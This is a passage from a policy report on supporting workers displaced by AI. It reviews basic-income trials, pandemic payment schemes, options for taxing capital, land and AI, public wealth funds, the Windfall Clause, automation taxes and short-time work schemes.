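| Alaska | Nearly every resident | $1,606 in 2019 | No overall change, but more part-time work |

The American trial, run by the non-profit OpenResearch, compared people who received $1,000 a month with 2,000 others who received $50. The larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less and that their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, it earned 29 cents less. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their spells out of work lasted an average of 8.8 months instead of 7.7, but they did not end up in better jobs.

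Recipients' mental distress and food shortages fell in the first year, but these improvements faded in the second and third, according to an OpenResearch report quoted by Futurism. University of Chicago Urban Labs' *ORUS Initial Findings* (2024) cautions that the early papers left out long-term effects and any benefits for recipients' children.

The Kenyan trial is better evidence about paying everyone, because the charity GiveDirectly paid every adult in the chosen villages. It assigned 295 villages at random to four groups: no payment, monthly payments for 12 years, the same monthly payments for two years, or a single payment of about $500. Banerjee and colleagues, two of whom are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, measured the results after about two years, when adults in the three paid groups had received similar amounts.

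In the villages promised 12 years of payments, the number of businesses outside farming rose by 25 percent and their net revenue nearly doubled. People did less paid farm work and more work for themselves, so total hours stayed about the same. Reports of depression fell substantially. Businesses grew noticeably less in the villages promised two years of payments, though people there had so far received the same amount. This suggests that people plan differently when they trust a payment to last, which is a reason to commit to income support for years instead of renewing it every few months. The one-off payment did at least as much for business, so a lump sum can also encourage investment.

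Finland's social insurance agency tested whether unemployed people would work more if they could keep their benefit after finding a job. In 2017 and 2018 it gave 2,000 of them a basic income about equal to their previous basic benefit, with no duty to look for work. They worked slightly more than the control group in the second year, but by then a new law had changed the benefit rules for other unemployed people, so the basic income may not explain all of the difference. Recipients also reported being more satisfied with life, though this result is less reliable because fewer than a third answered the survey.

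Alaska has paid a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The economists Jones and Marinescu compared the state with a weighted average of similar states and found no fall in total employment, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that people spent their dividends locally, creating jobs that offset any reduction in work. This is the best evidence from a whole economy, but the 2019 dividend was less than a seventh of a basic income of $12,000 a year.

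In all four cases, most people around the recipients still worked. Even among the low-income participants in the OpenResearch trial, 58 percent had jobs, according to Pathways to Work, a US government review of evidence. Those with jobs used the cash to top up their pay, and the others could look for work if they wanted more money. When Kenyan villagers did less farm labour, workers from other villages seem to have replaced them. The Kenyan payments also came from donors elsewhere, whereas a country that paid most of its adults would have to find the money itself.

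The trials mostly measured whether people work less when they receive cash. That question matters much less if employers no longer need the labour. A more relevant trial would replace the salaries of people whose occupations had disappeared. The closest so far is the AI Dividend, a charitable programme described by Thubron, which offers $1,000 a month for a year to only 25 to 50 workers hurt by AI.

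### How quickly governments paid people in the pandemic

Governments replaced far more income during the pandemic than in any of these trials. Britain announced its furlough scheme on 20 March 2020 and opened it to claims a month later. Through employers, the scheme paid staff who were not working 80 percent of their wages, up to £2,500 a month. At its peak in May, it covered 8.9 million jobs, or about three in ten employees. It cost about £70 billion over 18 months, and unemployment never rose far above 5 percent.

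The tax authority could act fast because employers already reported each worker's pay to it each time they ran payroll. It later estimated that about 5 percent of the money was lost to error and fraud. But the scheme missed people who had just changed jobs, and many who paid themselves through their own company. Furlough was designed to preserve jobs until customers came back. Paying an employer to keep an accountant's job open would make little sense if software had permanently taken over her work.

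The United States Congress passed a law on 27 March 2020 giving most adults $1,200. By mid-April the tax agency had sent money to more than 80 million people, whose bank details it already had from tax returns. Those who didn't file returns or had no bank account often waited much longer, and about 1.1 million early payments, worth $1.4 billion, went to people who had died.

Unemployment insurance expanded more slowly and with much more fraud. In mid-2020, only slightly more than half of first payments went out within three weeks. Congress extended the program to self-employed and gig workers, and at the peak about 40 million people, or one in six adults, were receiving benefits, according to CBPP. Equitable Growth reports that coverage of the unemployed rose to as much as 88 percent, though it varied widely between states.

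Congress also added a flat $600 a week to every claim. Lawmakers had considered raising each person's benefit to match their old wage, but many states' computers couldn't calculate the amount. The economists Ganong, Noel and Vavra estimated that, as a result, about three-quarters of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they used to earn. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated that $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits, or 11 to 15 percent of the total, had been lost to fraud.

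Equal payments arrived quickly because the government needed to know little more than who someone was and where to send the money. Payments tied to wages arrived quickly in Britain, where officials already had the wage records, and slowly in the United States, where 53 separate state and territorial systems had to check each claim. A government preparing for mass unemployment could therefore start by keeping an up-to-date register of residents and their bank accounts, and arrange to pay people without accounts through post offices or prepaid cards. To tie payments to past wages, it would also need to collect monthly pay records before people lost their jobs.

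Replacing incomes was still much easier in the pandemic than it would be in the planning case. Most workers on furlough or temporary layoff expected to go back to work, and governments could borrow heavily because people expected tax revenue to recover.

### Equal payments or a share of old pay

The strongest reason to tie payments to past wages is that people have made commitments based on those wages. In the earlier mortgage example, a household with take-home pay of $8,000 a month owed the bank $2,400 a month. If both adults lost their jobs and got $1,000 a month each, their combined $2,000 would not cover the mortgage payment. Replacing half their take-home pay would leave them $1,600 after the mortgage payment. If many households lost their wages at about the same time, tying payments to past wages would also protect the banks.

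Payments based on old wages become harder to defend as time passes. A former lawyer could still receive four times as much as a former cleaner twenty years after both jobs had disappeared. Someone who left school after the jobs had gone would receive nothing, however able or willing to work. Fewer and fewer people would have recent wages on which to base the payments.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives another reason to link payments to job loss. In its model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but most of the sales lost when that worker spends less would have gone to other firms. With ten equal firms, each bears only a tenth of the damage it causes, so together they automate more than is good for them. Severance pay or wage insurance reduces this damage by supporting the spending of people who lose their jobs. A basic income gives employed and unemployed people the same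 amount, so losing a job still cuts a worker's spending by as much as before, and firms' choices about automation don't change. In the model, a basic income still raises living standards and allows time for policies that do change those choices.

A government could combine the two by paying everyone the same basic amount and adding a temporary supplement for people who have just lost a job. For example, the supplement could start at half of any former pay above the basic amount and fall to zero over three years, which would give households time to sell a house or renegotiate their debts. If unemployment rose over thirty years instead of three, far fewer people would need the supplement.

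### Cash, services and rising prices

Health insurance is hard to buy alone, even with a cash income. In 2025 the average employer health plan for one person cost more than $9,000 a year. Someone paying that out of a $12,000 basic income would have less than $3,000 left for rent and food. *Shaping Markets* (2026), by the advocacy group Economic Security Project, proposes separating health insurance from employment, so that people who lose their jobs would keep their coverage. This would probably help more than a slightly larger payment, because public insurance covers sick people without charging them more.

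Cash also works badly when sellers can't supply more. On an island with 100 homes and no room to build, if every household receives an extra $500 a month, families bid up rents for the same homes, and landlords end up with much of the money. If builders can easily add homes, rents hardly change.

The evidence on prices is mixed. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in consumer prices near the Kenyan villages, but their estimates were too imprecise to exclude a meaningful rise. Landowners estimated that their land had risen in value by more than the money their households had received, partly because they had improved it and partly, it seems, because the villages had become more attractive to live in. In the United States, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that pandemic support may have added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021,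 when factories and ports were struggling to meet demand.

In the planning case, most of the cash would replace lost wages instead of adding to them. A couple who used to earn $166,000 and now receive $24,000 can't bid up rents overall. But people who no longer had to live near a job could move to cheap towns, where their payments would go further, and raise rents for those already there. Rents in expensive office districts would probably fall.

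Energy could be a bigger problem, because households would compete for electricity with the data centres running the AI that replaced their jobs. According to the Economic Security Project, American data centres tripled their electricity use between 2020 and 2024, and household electricity prices rose by 10 percent between 2022 and 2024. Data centres account for only part of that increase. If their demand continued to outpace the construction of power stations, part of any increase in cash payments would go to higher electricity bills. Building more power stations, or guaranteeing every household a basic amount of electricity at a fixed price, would then help people living on the payments more than increasing the payments would.

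## Finding the money and sharing ownership

Bostrom and colleagues base their figure of $40,000 a year for everyone on Earth, paid from 5 percent of world output, on this calculation:

7.6 billion people × $40,000 / 0.05 = $6,080 trillion a year

World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. The economy would therefore have to grow to about 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. Six doublings would multiply it by 64, which is about enough.

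Over the past century, world output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings take about 210 years. Bostrom and colleagues expect advanced machine intelligence to speed this up greatly. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that output could double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence. The table shows how long six doublings take at various growth rates, and how much 5 percent of output would pay each person after three years, starting from the higher 2017 figure and assuming a constant population.

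| Growth per year | Years for six doublings | Yearly payment per person after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 210 | $890 |
| 5% | 85 | $970 |
| 15% | 30 | $1,300 |
| 30% | 16 | $1,850 |
| 50% | 10 | $2,800 |
| 100% | 6 | $6,700 |

The American economy grows by about 15 percent a year in Anthropic's extreme scenario. If the whole world grew that fast while unemployment rose to 60 percent in three years, sharing out 5 percent of output would give each person about $1,300 a year by the end of that period, and the full $40,000 would still be 27 years away.

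Rich countries are much closer. The United States produces about $96,500 per resident, so that figure would need to double only about three times. But paying every American $40,000 today would take 41 percent of GDP. The $12,000 basic income, at 12 percent of GDP, is a more realistic target for the early years. Even that would need a large source of revenue other than wages.

### What to tax when wages disappear

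In the earlier example, machines replace 70 percent of workers and output does not fall. Of every $100 of national income, workers then receive $18 and owners of capital $82. The government needs $21 to keep its existing programmes and $12 for a basic income. A 25 percent tax on wages brings in $4.50, so owners would have to pay the other $28.50, or 35 percent of their income instead of 15 percent. That is below the 37 percent top federal tax rate on American wages. In the slump version, the same bill would take 63 percent of owners' income, though the payments would support spending and make such a slump less likely.

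So the money exists as long as output holds up. It is harder to know how much a tax would discourage investment and how easily people could avoid it. The table compares the main options, using the same example to estimate revenue from capital and consumption taxes.

| Source | What it might raise | Main side effect | How easy to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Another 15 points on the tax rate would pay for a basic income | Can discourage investment | Fairly easy, because firms can shift profits abroad |
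| Consumption | A 24% tax on household purchases would pay for a basic income | Raises prices for people without jobs too | Hard for most purchases |
| Land | At most 5% of national income, if that is what land earns | Owners with little cash may struggle to pay | Very hard, because land can't move |
| AI use | $20 billion from a 20% tax on $100 billion of sales | Slows useful adoption if businesses pay it too | Moderate, because users can run free models themselves |
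| Computing power | Depends on how much hardware stays in the country | Discourages new data centres | Easy for centres that companies haven't built yet |
| Company shares | $1.3 billion a year from 5% of a company worth $850 billion, at a 3% return | Investors may fear a second levy | Hard for existing companies, easier for new ones |

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out which of these taxes suit each stage of the transition. The choice depends heavily on the difference between a normal return and an economic rent. Suppose investors will build a data centre only if they expect to earn at least 8 percent, the normal return. If the centre earns 20 percent because it has few competitors, the other 12 percentage points are rent, or income beyond what was needed to attract the investment. Investors would still build the centre if a tax took only the rent,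 but not if it pushed their expected return below 8 percent.

Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption while people are still the main consumers. A constant consumption tax at rate *t* has the same effect as taxing wages and existing wealth once, at a rate of *t* / (1 + *t*). With a 25 percent tax, someone with $100 can buy goods worth $80, as if the government had taken a fifth of the money. But the tax doesn't penalise saving. If the $100 would double when invested, they can buy $80 of goods now or $160 later, so waiting still doubles what they can buy. A 50 percent tax on investment income would leave them with $150 later instead of $200, so some people would save less.

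Today, governments limit taxes partly because high rates discourage work. That matters less when employers want few workers, so consumption taxes could rise further. But if they rose too far, people would evade them on a large scale or do more things for themselves at home instead of paying for them.

A consumption tax also takes money from people living on public payments. At 24 percent, a $12,000 basic income buys only about $9,700 worth of goods, so the government would have to set the basic income higher to give people the same standard of living. Rich households would still pay far more than they received. Someone who spends $1 million a year would pay about $194,000 in tax and get $12,000 back.

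The United States would have to build most of the administrative system for such a tax, because it has state sales taxes but no national value-added tax (VAT), a consumption tax that firms collect at each stage of production. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that earlier tax innovations, including the modern income tax and VAT, followed major economic shifts, sometimes belatedly. In the planning case, a country that waited until unemployment reached 30 percent to start designing a VAT could easily finish too late.

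### Taxing AI, land and unusually high profits

Taxing AI to make its owners pay would raise little at present. A 20 percent tax on the $100 billion of annual revenue that Todd counted for OpenAI and Anthropic would raise $20 billion a year, about half of 1 percent of the cost of an American basic income. AI companies' sales would have to grow enormously before a tax on them could replace the income tax.

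Korinek and Lockwood would also tax AI only when a household buys it for its own use. If a bakery had to pay tax on the AI that plans its deliveries, it might keep using a more expensive method, which would waste resources. Taxes on households' chatbot subscriptions or robot cleaning avoid this problem because they work like any other consumption tax. A yearly charge on each robot or computer chip is a tax on investment, which they would generally leave for later. They would consider an earlier tax on machines that replace people, because it can encourage firms to develop machines that help people instead.

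Land is a better target in principle, since a tax can't reduce the amount of it. Korinek and Lockwood extend the idea to radio spectrum, satellite orbits and unique datasets. They warn against treating everything scarce as fixed in supply, because companies may find new deposits of rare earths if the reward is high enough. A land tax would be hard on people who own a house but have lost their wages. At 4 percent a year, an unemployed accountant whose house stands on a $200,000 plot would owe $8,000, two-thirds of a basic income. The government could let her defer the tax until she sells the house.

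Taxing rents from AI companies could raise more, but it's hard to tell rent from the reward for taking a risk. Suppose ten start-ups each spend $1 billion. Nine fail, and one brings in $15 billion. The winner's $14 billion profit looks like pure rent, but the ten together made only $5 billion on an investment of $10 billion. If the government takes half of the winner's profit and gives the losers nothing, investors as a group get back $8 billion, which is $2 billion less than they put in.

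A cash-flow tax can solve this problem. At a rate of 50 percent, the government pays half of all ten investments, or $5 billion, and takes half of the $15 billion that comes in. Investors put in $5 billion and receive $7.5 billion, so their return is 50 percent, the same as without the tax. But the government has to give refunds on the investments that fail, which few tax systems do in full, and voters may not like sending money to failed AI companies.

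Norway taxes its oil companies in roughly this way, at a combined rate of 78 percent, and they still drill. But they can't move the oil, while an AI company can train its models in another country. A government can limit capital flight by taxing profits according to where customers are. If a company makes 30 percent of its sales in a country, that country could tax 30 percent of its worldwide profit, wherever the company has its headquarters. Most American states already use sales to work out how much of a multistate company's profit they can tax.

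### If owners reinvest almost everything

Consumption taxes raise less if owners save most of their income, as in the example, where household spending falls from $70 to $49. Korinek and Lockwood consider an extreme case in which a few owners who already have everything they want, or AI systems that control the capital themselves, use nearly all the income to build more machines. Human consumption then shrinks as a share of the economy, and a tax on it raises too little.

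Governments would then have to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate is

1 − *β*

where *β* is how much people value consumption next year compared with the same consumption this year. If *β* is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent. It applies to the stock of capital as well as its earnings. If $100 of AI capital grew to $120 in a year, the government would take $4.80 and leave $115.20 to keep growing. If people care more about sharing the gains evenly over time, the best rate in the same example is about 11 percent, because the future will be much richer than the present anyway.

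The model assumes that the government can still collect the tax. That is doubtful if AI systems or a handful of owners control nearly all the capital, which is another reason to arrange public ownership before then.

### What Norway and Alaska show about public wealth funds

If a government owns shares in companies, it receives part of their profits without taxing them. Korinek and Lockwood regard this as a kind of insurance, because the shares should pay more if AI replaces workers and revenue from taxes on wages falls. If AI achieves less than expected, the shares earn little, but most people still have jobs and pay tax.

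The insurance could fail if AI replaced workers but competition kept AI companies' profits low. Most of the gains would then go to their customers and the owners of other businesses. A public wealth fund would therefore be safer if it held shares across the whole economy.

The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* mentions Norway and Alaska as models. Norway's oil fund invests only abroad, and a fiscal rule lets parliament spend about 3 percent of it in a typical year. According to The Fulcrum, the fund now holds $2.1 trillion and provides more money for the budget than oil profits do. Three percent of the fund is about $11,000 per Norwegian, close to the basic income of $12,000.

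Norway made its first deposit in 1996, so its fund took 30 years and a lot of oil revenue to build. An American fund of the same size per person would need about $128 trillion, nearly four times GDP. Saving at an ordinary pace would not build a fund that large in time. If the United States deposited 1 percent of GDP every year for ten years, and the investments grew four points faster than GDP, the fund would reach 12 percent of GDP. Spending 3 percent of it each year would give each American about $350 a year.

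Alaska's constitution requires at least a quarter of mineral royalties to go into the state's Permanent Fund and protects the principal, but it doesn't guarantee the yearly dividend to residents. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Residents who depended on the dividend for food and rent would have been in serious trouble. A fund meant to replace wages would therefore need legal protection for the payments as well as the assets.

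Public shareholdings may not help displaced workers unless rules direct the income to them. The American government already owns stakes in Intel, IBM and other companies, but Fortune (2026) reports that the income is not set aside for any specific use and that no rule would direct income from AI shares to people who lose their jobs.

### Giving each person their own capital

A government could instead put shares into individual accounts, an approach that Korinek and Lockwood call Universal Basic Capital. Officials would find it harder to take property from a critic than to stop a monthly payment. The United States has made a small start with Trump accounts, which Congress created in 2025. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If that money earns 7 percent a year, it will be worth about $3,400 when the child turns 18, which might help pay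 for a college course but would not replace a parent's salary.

Each account would need $400,000 to provide $12,000 a year at a 3 percent return. People with smaller accounts and no wages would soon have to sell their shares to pay for food. Something similar happened in Russia in 1992, when the government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many poor families sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of buyers gained control of valuable firms. Accounts that let people spend the income but not sell the shares would prevent this, but people could not withdraw the invested money in an emergency.

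Shares in a common fund are easier to protect from a forced sale than individual accounts are, but harder to protect from politicians. A government could combine the advantages of both by giving every resident a legal right to an equal part of a fund's income, and by making that right impossible to sell or take away.

### OpenAI's proposals and the push for public shares

In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of policy ideas. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes them as "early and exploratory" and offers grants of up to $100,000 for work that builds on them. The company's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, includes these proposals for sharing the gains:

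- Governments would shift taxes towards capital and AI-driven gains, so that they could keep paying for public programmes as wages changed.
- A national Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a direct share in growth from AI.
- Employers would turn savings from AI into better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours.

The summary gives no tax rates and no size for the fund. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI said the fund could own both AI companies and companies that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Owning both kinds makes sense because nobody knows which companies will end up with the profits. The proposal for employers is less useful in the planning case, because a better pension contribution doesn't help someone whose employer has replaced them.

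OpenAI has also talked with the Trump administration about donating shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described a possible 5 percent stake. Other AI companies would give similar amounts, and some of the shares might go into Trump accounts. The talks were still preliminary in July. Private investors then valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so 5 percent would have been worth about $43 billion. If a fund paid out 3 percent of that each year, each American would get less than $4 a year.

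In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give Americans half of the biggest AI companies, Fortune (2026) reported. The government would collect a one-time tax paid in shares, which would come with votes and board seats. Even with half of the shares, the companies would have to be worth about $274 trillion, or eight times American GDP, for a 3 percent payout to cover a basic income. The shares could become a major source of income if AI companies came to dominate the economy, but they would not pay for a basic income in the next few years.

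A surprise tax on existing shares can't discourage investments already made, but Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical because investors who have seen one such tax will expect another. A standing rule that every new AI company above a certain size must issue 10 percent of its shares to the public would be more predictable. It would still lower investors' returns, and some founders would set up elsewhere.

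The government would also profit from the success of companies it regulates. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* adds that a government with a large stake might feel compelled to rescue a failing company with public money, as governments rescued banks in 2008. Norway reduces these conflicts by spreading its fund across thousands of foreign companies, owning about 1.5 percent of each on average. An American fund would mostly buy shares in companies that the same government regulates, so independent managers and non-voting shares would be important. Sanders's bill makes the opposite choice so that the public has a say in what the companies do.

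Donated shares also pay nothing until there are profits. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI* puts OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 at $5.7 billion and its operating margin at minus 122 percent, which implies an operating loss of about $7 billion. The fund could sell the shares to investors who expect later profits, but the price could fall before it had sold many. Futurism objects that OpenAI's plan would tie public welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. That is a good reason not to make the fund the main source of income support, but donated shares would still be a useful addition to taxes.

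### A promise to share extreme profits

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that companies sign while such profits are still unlikely, because signing then costs them little. In return they would get goodwill from employees, customers and governments. The amount they owed would depend on their profits as a share of world output:

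| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2 percent of world output would pay 1 percent of the middle 0.9 points and 20 percent of the last point:

(0.01 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 1) = 0.209 percent of world output

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion. It would owe $488 billion, about a tenth of that profit. Divided among ten billion people, that is about $49 each.

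No company was near that level when they wrote. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world output, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco had reached the second band. The clause could also miss very large profits if many companies shared them. Fifty firms that each earned 0.09 percent of world output would together earn 4.5 percent of it and owe nothing. Mass unemployment could easily occur without any company reaching the highest bands, so the clause suits a world dominated by one company better than it suits the planning case.

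O'Keefe and colleagues consider several ways a company might escape the contract. It could move its profits to a subsidiary, but the contract could count the whole group's profits. It could sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit. Investors might prefer companies that hadn't signed, which would leave those that had short of money. A company could reduce that problem by promising shares instead of cash and selling new investors shares with a prior claim on profits.

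Enforcement is the weakest point. A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and it could hire the best lawyers or pressure lawmakers. Companies can also change such promises. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the rest going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it dropped the cap and gave the parent ordinary shares instead. A contract with an independent body that could sue would be harder to change than a company's own rules, but a tax would be more reliable than either.

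### Countries that lose jobs but have no AI companies

Suppose a British bank pays a Kenyan call centre $100 million a year, of which $60 million goes to Kenyan workers. The bank then switches to an American AI system that costs $20 million. The bank saves $80 million, the American company earns $20 million, and Kenya loses the wages and the taxes on them. Kenya can't easily tax either company, because the customer and the supplier are both abroad.

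O'Keefe and colleagues cite research finding that new technology already weakens poorer countries' main trade advantage, cheap labour. They add that people in rich countries may buy fewer imports if they lose their jobs, so poorer countries could lose export work before machines can do it.

Kenya would have more options if a Kenyan bank replaced its Kenyan staff with AI. It could tax the bank's higher profits and charge VAT when Kenyans bought AI services from abroad. Many countries already require foreign sellers of digital services to register and pay VAT. Kenya could also tax land and minerals, and electricity and copper might become more valuable if data centres needed more of them. None of these taxes would fully replace lost export earnings, but a government could collect them without having any control over an AI company.

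Special taxes on foreign technology companies are riskier for a small country. In June 2025, Canada dropped a planned 3 percent tax on the revenue of large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. VAT is easier to defend because it treats domestic and foreign sellers alike. Countries could also act together, since leaving all of Africa would cost an AI company much more than leaving Kenya.

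A country can also own shares in AI companies based elsewhere, as Norway does through its fund. But to pay each person $1,000 a year at a 3 percent return, a fund needs about $33,000 per person, or about $1.7 trillion for a country of 50 million people. The countries that most need such a fund can't afford to build one, so someone else would have to contribute.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that everyone has a claim to a share, because developing superintelligence puts everyone at risk. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would suffer if it went badly. They add that an extremely rich country could transform life elsewhere by giving away just 0.1 percent of its GDP, so the most important thing would be that it gave something.

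That level of wealth is a long way off. Today, 0.1 percent of American GDP is $33 billion, or about $4 for each person outside the United States. The American economy would have to be about 240 times larger for the same 0.1 percent to give each of them $1,000 a year. In the early years, a rich country would have to give a much larger percentage of its GDP to provide that much, while millions of its own voters were losing their jobs.

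The Windfall Clause could send money abroad without a vote in any parliament, because the company would owe it by contract. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether to divide the money equally among countries or among people, and whether to pay poorer countries sooner. Equal amounts per country would give each person in Iceland thousands of times as much as each person in India. Equal amounts per person would avoid that, and paying the poorest countries first would favor the governments least able to raise money themselves.

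## Slowing or redirecting the replacement of workers

Taxes and shared ownership support people after they have lost their jobs to machines. A government could also try to save the jobs, either by slowing automation or by encouraging firms to use machines that make workers more valuable. Economists have a good argument for slowing automation modestly while displaced workers can still move into other occupations. That argument is much weaker in the planning case, where few such occupations remain.

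### Why firms may automate too fast

Slowing automation usually means giving up some output to protect workers. But *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) argues that slowing automation can make the economy more efficient, because people who lose their jobs can't borrow against their future earnings. On this argument, even a government that doesn't care about equality could have reason to slow automation.

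Suppose slower automation would give a bookkeeper an extra $1,000 this year but cost him $2,000 in ten years, because the economy would then be less productive. If he could borrow $1,000 at 5 percent interest, he would do better to take the loan and let automation go ahead, since he would owe only $1,629 in ten years. But banks rarely lend to unemployed bookkeepers, and if he is behind on his rent, he might reasonably prefer the $1,000 now. His employer weighs present and future profits at the market interest rate and has no reason to take his overdue rent into account.

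Beraja and Zorzi fit their model to American wages since 1980. In the model, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without intervention and in 22 years under the best policy. Under that policy, the government would tax automation at about 5 percent at first, raise the rate to 7 percent over a decade and end the tax by year 25. Workers in automated occupations would gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, while other workers would lose 0.19 percent and later generations 0.08 percent.

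The overall gain is 0.20 percent. It was 4 percent in Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 draft, so the estimate depends heavily on the details of the model. The government could help displaced workers just as much by giving them about $20,000 each, or roughly three months of the average American wage.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, study the same problem with a simpler model. Workers whose jobs machines can do earn

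wage = cost of the machine × (1 + tax rate)

If a machine does an hour's work for $20, a 10 percent tax on the machine lets a worker charge $22 for the same work. The tax is useful because people change occupation slowly. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7 percent of American workers in routine jobs moved to other kinds of work each year. These workers' incomes fell by 12 percent between 1985 and 2000. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the best policy would have been a tax of 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1 percent by 2020 in the version with the fastest phase-out.

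Lehr and Restrepo found no benefit from slowing technical progress itself. A tax on using machines raises money that the government can share out, whereas slower invention raises none and leaves everyone with worse machines. Their results therefore don't support pausing AI research. *AI 2040*'s proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 needs a different justification, such as the danger of losing control of it.

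Taxes of this size would barely slow the changes in the planning case. If the cost of a machine halves every year, a 10 percent tax delays the point at which it becomes cheaper than a worker by about seven weeks. Delaying it by three years would require a 700 percent tax. Workers would also need other occupations to move into, and in both models those occupations are still hiring. If 2.7 percent of workers changed occupation each year, only 8 percent would have done so after three years, and it would take 26 years for half of them to do so.

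*The AI Layoff Trap* supports a larger tax, equal to the sales that each layoff costs a firm's rivals. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and spends half her income on the products of ten competing firms, one of which employs her. If she were laid off, benefits or a new job would replace 30 percent of her pay. Each hour of lost work would cost the ten firms $10.50 in sales (0.5 × 0.7 × $30). Nine-tenths of that would fall on her employer's rivals, so the tax would be $9.45 an hour. Voluntary restraint doesn't work in the model, because each firm profits from automating no matter what the others do.

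If software does the clerk's work for $4 an hour, her employer saves $26 an hour and would still replace her after paying the tax. The tax would protect only jobs that are expensive to automate. The tax is also unnecessary if the government replaces all lost pay, because customers would then keep spending.

### Steering technology towards workers

Governments could try to influence which machines people invent. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, compare navigation systems with self-driving cars. Both are useful, but navigation systems let people with little local knowledge work as drivers, while self-driving cars replace drivers.

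Such inventions create the most work where customers would buy much more at a lower price, as in nursing when many patients are waiting for care. Korinek and Stiglitz add that firms may choose a less efficient technology because it makes workers easier to replace, which weakens the workers' bargaining position.

Governments already influence whether firms replace workers, often without meaning to. They tax labour more heavily than other inputs, which encourages firms to do without it. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo find that firms gain little productivity from the last tasks they automate, though automating them still displaces workers. They also find that cutting taxes on labour would raise employment much more than the capital tax cuts the United States made between 2000 and 2018. Governments also fund a lot of AI research and could favour projects that help people do their jobs. General-purpose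 AI is difficult to steer this way, though, because a model that helps a bookkeeper this year may be able to do the whole job after an upgrade.

The table gives a hypothetical example of when steering is better than redistribution. In each period, inventors can build either a machine that replaces workers or one that assists them.

| | Workers' income | Owners' income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, replacement | $40 | $80 | $120 |
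| Early, assistant | $60 | $50 | $110 |
| Later, replacement | $20 | $180 | $200 |
| Later, assistant | $60 | $55 | $115 |

If the government could move money from owners to workers at no cost, it should always choose the replacement machine and share the larger total. But taxes discourage investment, and administration uses up some of the money. In the early period, giving workers the missing $20 leaves everyone better off only if each dollar they receive costs owners less than $1.50. If it costs them more, the assistant is the better choice. In the later period, redistribution is better even if each dollar costs owners $3.

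Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) reach the same general conclusion. Steering is worth more where safety nets are inefficient. As machines reduce the value of labour, steering becomes more valuable up to a critical point, then less valuable, and governments should rely more on redistribution. The planning case is probably past that point. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that steering should then aim at human well-being more than productivity, which fits the evidence that work can benefit people beyond its pay.

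### Paying firms to keep their staff

Under a short-time work scheme, a firm that loses business cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing people, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Germany's version, *Kurzarbeit*, normally replaces 60 percent of lost take-home pay, or 67 percent for parents. A childless worker whose hours fall by half therefore keeps about 80 percent of her take-home pay. *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2022) reports that such schemes covered 15 percent of employees in Germany, 31 percent in Italy and 35 percent in France in April 2020.

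Cheng and Schaal (2026), in *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, credit *Kurzarbeit*, Germany's short-time work scheme, with helping the country become the only G7 member to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. But *Short-Time Work Extensions* (2024), which uses German records from 2009 to 2021, found that firms mostly put workers on the scheme who would probably have stayed anyway. Workers above retirement age, who weren't eligible, kept their jobs at the same rate as eligible workers.

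Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux, in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work*, found that France's short-time work scheme saved jobs in badly hit firms during the 2008–09 recession, while other firms took the money and cut hours without saving any jobs. Giupponi advises governments to make firms pay part of the cost, so that firms with little need for help don't apply (Bocconi University).

Like Britain's furlough scheme, short-time work does little good if the lost work never comes back, and can then make hiring harder for growing firms. It could still be useful early in the transition. Cheng and Schaal cite research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. Short-time work could spread out some of those layoffs.

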